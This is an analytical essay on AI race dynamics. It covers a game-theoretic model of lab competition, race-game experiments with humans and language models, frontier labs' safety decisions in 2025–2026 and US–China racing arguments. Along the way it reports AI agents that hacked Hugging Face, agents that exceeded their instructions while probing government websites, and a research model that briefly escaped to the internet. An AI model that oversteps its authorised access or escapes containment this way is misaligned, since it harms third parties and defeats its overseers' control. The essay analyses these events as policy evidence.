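Gan's model, from November 2026, estimates how much faster AI labs go when they compete than they would if they chose their speed together. It covers a "takeoff" period, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. Each of three labs chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research and the rest serves customers. Safety knowledge accumulates over time, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the future value of all three.

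| | Share for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The top row is an input to the model. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes the 50%. He then adjusts the strength of the commercial contest until racing labs choose that share. The model calculates the other two rows using further scenario judgements about how quickly safety research reduces the danger. The common rule is the one that maximises the labs' joint profits, which exclude harm to everyone else.

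Two forces make the labs go faster than the rule. A lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of leading the market, but the labs as a group gain nothing from this contest because one of them will lead anyway. Each lab's speed also endangers the value of all three labs, but the lab counts only its own loss. Acting together, the labs would accept another month of delay if it reduced the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for a month's discounting. A racing lab would need a reduction of about 8.3 points to accept the same delay. The contest accounts for 7.5 points of the difference, and the uncounted danger to the other labs accounts for 0.5.

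By that measure the contest seems to account for almost the whole problem, but its share depends on which force one removes first, because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger also gives three times as much weight to the contest.

| | Full-speed risk of 75% | Full-speed risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Contest's share of the gap, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
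| Contest's share of the gap, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

If full-speed development is less dangerous, the uncounted danger explains, on average, more of the gap than the contest does. Reducing only the commercial reward for being first would then leave more of the problem unsolved.

If one lab alone cuts its research to 0.06%, the limit under the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction if the limit bound all three labs.

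Ideal open source, which keeps the labs permanently tied, would remove both forces. There would be no contest, and each lab's research would bring everyone's arrival forward and raise everyone's danger in the same proportion, so each lab would weigh speed against danger as the group does. Research would fall to 0.06%, the level under the common rule, compared with 0.33% if only the contest disappeared. The calculation leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the same publications.

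Gan also applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies accepted safety audits but no limit on speed. He concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from going faster. If the audits led every lab to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the labs would respond by raising capability research to 75%, and the risk would fall only to 54%. With the same share used for safety, a common rule on speed would reduce the risk to about 4%. The model does not address whether auditors would catch a dangerous system before its release.

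For some plausible inputs the calibration fails, meaning that no strength of contest makes racing labs choose 50%. This happens in any of four cases:

- Takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months.
- The chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%.
- A 12-month pause at the start would still leave a risk above about 49%.
- More than about 79% of the danger comes from having powerful systems in use, as opposed to training new ones.

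The first two are plausible. The forecasts that Gan cites give median takeoff times of 9 to 18 months, and surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, although they do not assume a full-speed takeoff. The labs do not necessarily slow down when the calibration fails. If takeoff lasts 9 or 12 months and the contest is as strong as in the main case, they devote the maximum of 95% to capability research. If the risk is very low, they devote more than 50% to it even without a contest.

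A more basic limitation is that the labs choose their research shares once and cannot respond to each other later. A 75% risk over 18 months is an average hazard of about 92% a year, far above both cutoffs in the earlier example. Fudenberg and Koh's firms could sustain pacing at that hazard, unless takeoff also made profits grow much faster than in the example. In Gan's model, a voluntary agreement on speed collapses because nobody can respond to a breach by speeding up.

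### People and language models in a race game

Small-scale experiments can test whether rivals return each other's restraint. In the race game of Fernández Domingos and Han, players tended to copy their rival's last move, which is the kind of response pacing requires. The payoffs also show how much the players could gain from restraint.

The player who was further ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and tied players split it. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback. The probability of a setback was the group's maximum (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development.

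In a nine-round race, two players who are always safe earn 59 each. Two who are always unsafe earn 68 each before any setback, or an expected 61 in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. Mutual restraint is far better in the two riskier groups. But a player can win the whole prize from an always-safe rival by being unsafe in a single round. Even in the 90% group, this carries only a 10% risk of a setback and raises the player's expected earnings from 59 to about 99. The game therefore rewards small violations, as the 2013 model does.

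People chose unsafe development in 56% of the first five rounds. They did so more often in the 10% group than in the other two, so danger had some effect, but the researchers added that group only after seeing how the first participants behaved. Players' appetite for risk, measured by a gambling task before the race, did not predict their behavior.

The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the evidence for copying. When both players had just chosen safe development, those who were behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this result is statistically significant only if the analysis also controls for each player's first move. Even the full analysis explains little of the variation in individual choices.

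*Humans Are More Diverse*, from August 2026, repeats the game with seven language models. Over the first five rounds, unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, at 54%.

The effect of risk on the models' choices also differed widely. Gemini 3 Flash went from 100% unsafe choices at the lowest risk level to 54% at the highest, while GPT-5-nano stayed between 12% and 15% at every level. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from almost always making unsafe choices at low risk to almost never making them at high risk. Each model kept to a fairly narrow range of behaviour, whereas the human players varied widely.

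These differences are weak evidence of any settled attitude to risk. In the models tested for this, describing the company's executive in the prompt as risk-seeking instead of cautious raised the rate of unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers checked this in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the group of seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time, and the expected payoff only 17% of the time.

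Races with three to five players do not settle the dispute about the number of rivals either. GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano made them 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. The payoffs changed with the number of players, so even a clear trend would have been hard to interpret.

Neither experiment can show how real AI companies would behave. The players had no regulators, could not negotiate and knew how capable their rival was. A setback affected only the player who suffered it, and nobody could pause, since even the safe choice moved a player forward. To test whether a shared danger slows a race, an experiment would need a disaster that ends the game for everyone and an option to stop until the danger has passed.

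## The leading AI companies in 2025 and 2026: what their conduct shows

Unlike the players in a race game, real companies can pause, talk to one another and ask for rules. But if the race argument is right, a company will sometimes drop a safety measure it would have kept if it had no rival. Clear cases of this are stronger evidence than statements about competitive pressure, which companies and their staff may have other reasons to make. In 2025 and 2026 there were many such statements but few clear cases.

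### Testing times and safety policies

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing of new models from months to days, and linked the change to competition. OpenAI said automated tests had made the work more efficient. If the newspaper's sources were right, the change is close to what the race argument implies. But shorter tests are not necessarily worse, and outsiders could not tell what the longer ones would have caught.

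In the same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards its models need. A new provision allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that it adds little to the overall risk, and remain more careful than the rival.

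The provision makes some sense for misuse, because one company's refusal to help a person build a weapon achieves less if another company's model will help. It makes less sense for loss of control, because each badly controlled system adds a danger of its own. The last condition prevents the worst kind of spiral, since two companies that must each stay more careful than the other cannot keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other. But it still ties OpenAI's minimum to its least careful serious rival, much as the most reckless player sets the level in Polborn's model. The provision permits lower safeguards, but its existence doesn't show that a company has lowered them.

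In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment, part of its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures were not ready. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for one company to bind itself while competitors raced ahead. This is the clearest case of race dynamics in the period, because a company gave up a safety commitment and named its rivals as the reason. However, nobody outside Anthropic can say whether the commitment would ever have stopped a training run.

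*Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports that Russell told a summit in New Delhi that he believes each chief executive "wants to disarm" but cannot do so "unilaterally", because competitors would take the company's place and its investors would remove the chief executive at once. He named nobody. Later in 2026, OpenAI's conduct partly tested his claim about investors.

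### The July break-in and OpenAI's first pause

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face happened during an internal OpenAI test of the agents' hacking ability and caught the company's officials unaware, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026).

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,200 a day later (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement.

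The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They added that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a later slowdown would need, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

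Some of the signatories make the decisions that the statement describes as constrained, so they are well placed to know about the pressure, but they also have an interest in describing their choices as forced. The statement doesn't identify any safety measure that a company gave up.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, was more hopeful. He wrote that he signed the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. Common knowledge would not change the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma played once, but it can help where racing and pacing are both equilibria, as they can be in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing coordination mechanisms without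 waiting for the government.

Three weeks later OpenAI slowed down without any such agreement. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the decision to the attack on Hugging Face and to preliminary evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. A model at that level could attack well-defended critical systems without human help.

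The pause was partial. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for its latest deployment models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, while smaller runs and evaluations continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the whole industry would eventually have to coordinate on common safety standards and that OpenAI would act alone until then, as the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi reported in *Breaking: Change in OpenAI's Next-Generation Astra Project* (2026).

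OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system would add about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered, according to Liu (2026), in *OpenAI Suspends Frontier Model Training for Two Weeks*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious behaviour. A company that runs such monitoring has less computing power for everything else, so a rival that doesn't gains an advantage.

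OpenAI was also under commercial pressure at the time. Liu reports that its revenue rose 18% to $6.7 billion in the second quarter, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's revenue was more than $11.5 billion in the same quarter, and some of OpenAI's shareholders were disappointed. Unlike the players who fell behind in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, OpenAI became more careful while it was behind, at least in revenue.

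OpenAI's slowdown is evidence against the simplest version of the race argument, in which no company can ever slow down alone, but it is weaker evidence against the argument as a whole. OpenAI had just had a serious accident, and another could have driven away customers and brought lawsuits or regulation, so it had selfish reasons to be careful. Altman said that the pause would affect more distant releases but that OpenAI still expected to launch new models soon. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the slowdown.

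Outsiders could not check what the pause had achieved either. Online commenters quoted by Liu asked what evidence outsiders would see that the safeguards were adequate. Some suspected that safety could become an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. This matters to competitors as well as the public, because a rival that cannot verify a pause has little reason to match it.

### Warnings from inside the companies

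On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution in *An Alien Mind*. He had a "strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. He judged that no company had solved alignment (getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

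Pachocki promised that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but he thought broader measures were also necessary. Mowshowitz (2026), in his commentary *An Alien Mind*, interprets these measures as including international coordination to enforce formal safety standards. Pachocki's promise is consistent with his view that broader measures are needed if one company can slow down for a while but cannot make the field safe by itself. But the promise counts against any claim that competition leaves OpenAI no choice at all.

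Competition can also influence what companies research. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics but gave this low priority, because he thought recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research were more urgent. Mowshowitz blames competitive pressure for pushing work towards self-improvement, while Pachocki cites his hope that automated researchers will help solve alignment. Both motives lead to much the same research programme, so outsiders can't infer the motive from the choice of research.

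Mowshowitz also describes how a misunderstanding could weaken safety practices even if no company had cut them first. Companies monitor some models by reading the reasoning they write out before they answer. After leaks about changes to Astra's design, Pachocki hurried to correct misunderstandings that might have started a race to the bottom on this monitoring. If other companies had wrongly concluded that OpenAI no longer cared whether its models' reasoning was readable, they might have stopped caring too.

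OpenAI's research was accelerating at the same time. On the day of Pachocki's essay, the company reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). Two days later, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had settled one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

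Also on 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving his job as a researcher at Anthropic. He said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). He estimated that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already" (Wall Street Journal, cited in Parekh (2026), *OpenAI's ‘Alien Mind’ Essay, & Asimov's Three Laws*).

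Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

Someone who resigns gives up a job, so a resignation is better evidence of sincerity than a signature. But the person's explanation of why the companies behave as they do is still an opinion. Hubinger's post fits the race argument especially well because he describes an employer that means well and continues anyway. His description would also fit a company that simply thinks the benefits are worth the risk.

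### Amodei's proposal to slow down

Amodei joined the calls for a slowdown on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was increasingly helping to build AI. Second, the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that a group of agents that was more capable but no better aligned could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of harm. He noted that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

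His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government support where the law requires it.
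3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking into account how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately and asked governments to require it of other companies. The remaining steps depend on other companies and states. He did not propose to halt training, and he wanted the slowdown to preserve commercial advantage and the American lead. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk, because researchers could now study models capable enough to reveal how alignment fails. In 2023, when others first called for a pause, he had thought researchers could do little useful work with the extra time.

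The first step matches Fudenberg and Koh's suggestion for dealing with hidden capabilities. But verifying a speed limit helps only if the companies have already agreed on one. Until then, if evaluators report that a company is moving dangerously fast, its competitors can respond by speeding up.

The second step also faces a legal problem. Antitrust law usually targets agreements between competitors to restrict what they produce. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of an antitrust investigation may deter companies even from running joint safety tests and sharing information, including where the public would clearly benefit. In June 2026, after Anthropic's research institute wrote in an essay that the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, Felstead (2026) warned that antitrust law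 might prevent a coordinated pause.

Antitrust law gives the companies a better excuse than competition alone, because an executive who would slow down if rivals did too may be unable to ask them directly. It also explains why so many of the proposals are addressed to the US government. But it does not stop a company from slowing down by itself, as OpenAI had done the month before.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, both responded favourably. Their approval is weak evidence of cooperation, because a company loses nothing by favouring a common limit that does not yet exist and would gain if others adopted one first.

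### A second pause and a White House accord

OpenAI stopped training its latest models again in late September. It announced the halt hours after disclosing that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. The company said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again, according to *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report published by KQED. It later said it had stopped because an internal research model had briefly escaped, using a faulty setting to get limited access to the internet.

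On 29 September, while that pause was in force, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models are supposed to establish:

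- Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these and makes sure that problems get fixed.

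None of the four measures limits how fast a company may develop AI, so Gan does not expect the accord to slow the race. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and left open the possibility of turning the measures into law.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. On the same day, OpenAI presented products designed to make AI more persistent and independent, and the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI neglected safety, but this would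 support the race argument only if the executives ignored the warnings to keep up with a rival, rather than because they thought the warnings were mistaken or wanted to save money.

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October, two days after the signing. The Chinese financial news service Wallstreetcn gives that date in *OpenAI Has Resumed Frontier AI Training*. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had tightened its security and barred internet access during training. The second halt ended less than a week after its announcement, but it led to a change that addressed the fault OpenAI had found.

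These pauses partly test Russell's claim about investors. OpenAI stopped some of its most important training twice in three months, and Altman said he would delay the company's stock market launch until it could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI still had access to capital, and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. So investors tolerated short pauses after accidents. They may be less patient with a year-long pause, particularly if a competitor uses the time to take the company's customers.

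Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) went further by proposing principles for legislation. He wants the law to require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and to set speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement and pace the frontier more generally. He said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hoped to make them more formal. He still rejected a stop or a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and he did not propose leaving the race.

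### Other explanations for the warnings

Amodei argues that competition need not make AI more dangerous. In what he calls a "race to the top", a company shows that a safety practice is workable, and its rivals copy it to avoid losing staff, customers or public goodwill. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done this, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

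This mechanism is plausible, and it fits Askell and colleagues' point that customers and liability can make unsafe products expensive. The events after September are consistent with it. Anthropic committed to using outside evaluators, and then Anthropic and five other companies signed an accord that included outside assessment. By late October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research were reporting new weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems. But OpenAI's own accidents gave it a strong reason to admit inspectors regardless of what Anthropic did, so the sequence doesn't show that one company's example influenced the others.

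The mechanism should also work better for some measures than for others. A company that publishes a safety technique may attract good researchers and lose little. A company that delays its best model for six months gives its rivals time to win customers, and it would keep those customers only if they valued the delay more than a better product. Amodei partly accepts this, saying that the race to the top works best for the leading company but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. His plan relies on coordination to bring about the slowdown, which suggests he does not expect a company's example alone to produce it.

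A more cynical explanation is that the warnings protect established companies. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists regulatory capture among the immediate criticisms of the employees' statement. On this view, leading companies exaggerate the danger to obtain rules they can afford to follow and newcomers cannot, or a limit on the pace of development that preserves the current ranking. Other critics asked why the industry wanted Washington to stop work that the industry could stop on its own.

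The race argument's reply to the second complaint is that a company that stops alone gives up its position while its rivals continue to create most of the danger, as in Gan's model. The complaint is fairer when applied to measures that do little harm to a company's competitive position, such as publishing a policy for reporting serious incidents. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios in September that OpenAI did not yet have such a policy but was working on one.

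The suspicion of capture is harder to dismiss, because both explanations predict that companies will ask for a common limit. A company caught in a race wants one so that it can be careful without losing ground, while a company protecting its market share wants one so that nobody can catch up. Karpf points out that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, his company was winning it, preparing to go public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf agrees that competition for customers and investment is dangerous, and he grants for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

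Some facts count against the cynical explanation. People from companies in different positions signed the employees' statement, including senior researchers at Meta and OpenAI, who would not obviously benefit from a limit that preserved Anthropic's lead. Coxon gave up his job, and OpenAI's pauses slowed only OpenAI. These facts are weaker evidence against the possibility that sincere warnings lead to rules that happen to favour the largest firms. Whether a rule favours them would depend on its details, such as whether a speed limit applies only above a certain level of computing power.

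Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, argued in September that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts.

If he is right, this casts doubt on the companies' account of themselves. A legally required audit of every developer removes most of the disadvantage of being careful, so a company should welcome it if competition is all that stops the company from being more careful. OpenAI may have preferred one national rule to many state rules. If not, its opposition suggests that it also objects to the cost or the scrutiny. The lobbying is also evidence against the simple theory of regulatory capture, in which large companies want demanding regulation because they can afford it.

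The companies also argue against binding themselves on the grounds that no American rule would bind their Chinese competitors. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause" when he made the same point in the week of Coxon's resignation.

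## The United States and China: the argument for winning and the replies

Bessent's remark is part of a longer argument that the United States should build the most powerful AI first, even if hurrying makes a catastrophe more likely. The argument has four premises:

1. Powerful AI gives whoever builds it first a decisive advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage". Trump said in July 2026 that whoever wins the race "is probably going to win, period", as Greminger (2026) reports in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*.
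2. China will not stop. Aschenbrenner wrote that it "isn't at all out of the game yet". In September 2026 Trump rejected a slowdown because he thought it would let China catch up, according to TechRadar's article on *Pacing the Frontier*.
3. A Chinese victory would be worse than the added risk. Aschenbrenner thought "the free world's very survival" was at stake. In June 2026 Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" in AI, as Seth (2026) reported in *America's ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. He ranked it above safety problems and job losses, according to ifeng's *US Treasury Secretary Talks Wildly* (2026).
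4. A leader can spend its lead on safety. Aschenbrenner argued that a comfortable lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and work on alignment. Bessent has a different use for the lead. In The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he doubts that there would be any talks if China were ahead, and says the United States will set "best practices" and "roll those out to the world".

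### Whether a lead buys safety

Anyone who holds the third premise strongly will find the fourth hard to act on. A government that regards a Chinese victory as the worst possible outcome will be reluctant to give up any of its lead, even for safety. In the 2013 race model, a leading team also chooses less safety the more it minds losing. Trump was similarly reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

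Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also argue, in *Against racing to AGI*, that racing leaves less time for safety research. If racing doubled the speed of development, each generation of models would be the newest for six months instead of twelve. Researchers would have half as long to study it, or to use it for safety research, before a more capable one replaced it. They would reach each level of capability knowing less about safety than they would have at the slower pace.

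Supporters of racing reply that safety research needs the most capable models, both to study and as research assistants, so slowing AI would slow safety research too. The objection still holds, because it concerns how long researchers spend with models at each level of capability. But it assumes that a racing country puts no more people and computing power into safety each month than a cautious one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a racing country to put in less, because competition shifts people and computing power towards capabilities. They cite reports that OpenAI never gave its superalignment team the 20% of computing power it had promised.

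Racing also makes warnings less useful. Much safety research consists of tests that show when a model has become dangerous, and such a test helps only if the developer can then stop.

Even a complete solution to alignment would leave other dangers. A government could use an obedient AI to dominate everyone else, a rival could start a war to prevent that, or people could gradually hand over so much power to AI systems that they cannot take it back. Treaties, laws and new institutions might reduce these dangers, but faster AI research does little to speed up lawmaking or negotiations.

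Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the premises that make a race attractive also make it self-defeating. If the winner could dominate every other country, a state about to lose would have a strong reason to attack first. An AI powerful enough to overwhelm a rival state would also be very dangerous if its makers lost control of it, and whoever did control it could threaten their own country's democracy. Supporters of racing could avoid these conclusions by claiming less for AI, for example that it brings large military gains but no lasting dominance. But then a country could recover from coming second, and would have less reason to risk catastrophe to win.

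Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be decisive. If AI advanced through 30 levels of capability, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A large lead is also hard to keep, because a rival can steal the model. They put the leading companies' security at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where level 5 can keep out the best-resourced state attackers. If China can steal each new American model, racing speeds up China's progress too, and the United States has little lead time to use for safety.

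### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their case in four payoff tables, each changing one number in the previous one. The table below combines them and shows the payoffs to one of two identical states.

| | Neither races | Only this state races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is more dangerous than supporters think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
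| Winning is less decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma, since each state does better by racing whatever its rival does. In the second row, the race is more dangerous, so both states get less, but each has the same reason to race. In the third row, a state whose rival holds back gets 3 whether or not it races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but a state still never does worse by racing than by holding back, and it does better by racing if its rival races.

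So the argument depends mainly on the last change. With a payoff of 5 for mutual restraint, a state does best by holding back if its rival holds back, and by racing if its rival races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. Each state's best choice depends on how much it trusts the other. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 5*q* and racing is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), so restraint is better when *q* is above one third. In the third row, restraint is never better, even at *q* = 1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum care only about the order of the payoffs, so the exact figure of one third means little.

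A supporter of racing can object that the rise from 3 to 5 assumes cooperation would work well enough to make everyone safer, which the two philosophers need to show. The philosophers' evidence is that rivals cooperated during the Cold War and that a catastrophe would hurt the winner too. Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, also cites the agreements on the ozone layer and nuclear proliferation. These examples show that hostile states can make agreements, but most did not require a great power to give up something it expected to bring military dominance.

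The table could also make racing look better than it is. If a second state in the race adds enough danger, joining could be worse than letting the rival win, and restraint would then be the best choice whatever the rival did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave this possibility open.

### Whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, questions the second premise in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He found that neither China's public statements nor the available evidence about its investment showed that it was racing to build AGI. He also argues that talk of a race creates mistrust, which makes cooperation harder. Such talk can benefit the people who use it. OpenAI, for example, opposed some copyright rules, arguing that they would hurt the United States in its race with China.

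Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agreed in 2025 that a race to AGI had not begun. Governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers released many leading models for anyone to download. They warned that a country that starts racing may convince its rival to do the same.

This evidence is now dated. By 2026 American leaders were describing AI as a race they had to win, and Bessent said in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won it, as Gonzalez (2026) reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*. The evidence about China is harder to interpret. China is building its own AI chips, but it might be doing so for economic reasons or because American export controls have cut off its supply. Xi has repeatedly called for cooperation on AI safety, but this is weak evidence of restraint because a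 country that is behind gains from any limit that slows the leader.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states deter each other from building superintelligence. If one state tried to gain a decisive lead, its rivals would sabotage the project, at first covertly, then with open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres. A state that expected its project to fail would have little reason to start it. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

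The main objection is that this arrangement could become unstable as data centres become harder to hack. If AI systems find and repair security flaws quickly enough, sabotage and cyberattacks may stop working, and missiles would be the only threat left. A state that wrongly believed a rival's data centre was being used to train a dangerous system might then fire missiles at it and start a nuclear war. Deterrence would also fail if one government did not believe the threat, or did not realise it had crossed a line.

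It would probably also be temporary, because as chips and training methods improve, developers may no longer need the giant data centres that make good targets. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still don't dismiss the proposal, partly because an unrestrained race carries its own nuclear risk. For example, AI could help a state find an enemy's missile submarines, which would make the enemy less confident that it could retaliate after a first strike. They cannot say which risk is greater.

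### The talks of autumn 2026

The United States and China agreed to hold official talks on AI after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Amodei's September plan to slow AI development while keeping the American lead did not help relations. He wrote that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world". According to TechRadar, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. Guo was objecting more to the hostility to China than to slower development. From China's point of view, a plan that slows everyone but preserves the American lead would keep China permanently in second place.

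On 20 September Bessent proposed a system for the United States and China to alert each other to AI incidents, but kept American export controls on chips out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Trump and Xi agreed to set up such a channel at a three-day summit in Washington later that week, and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). But a week after the summit, The Star reported that Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

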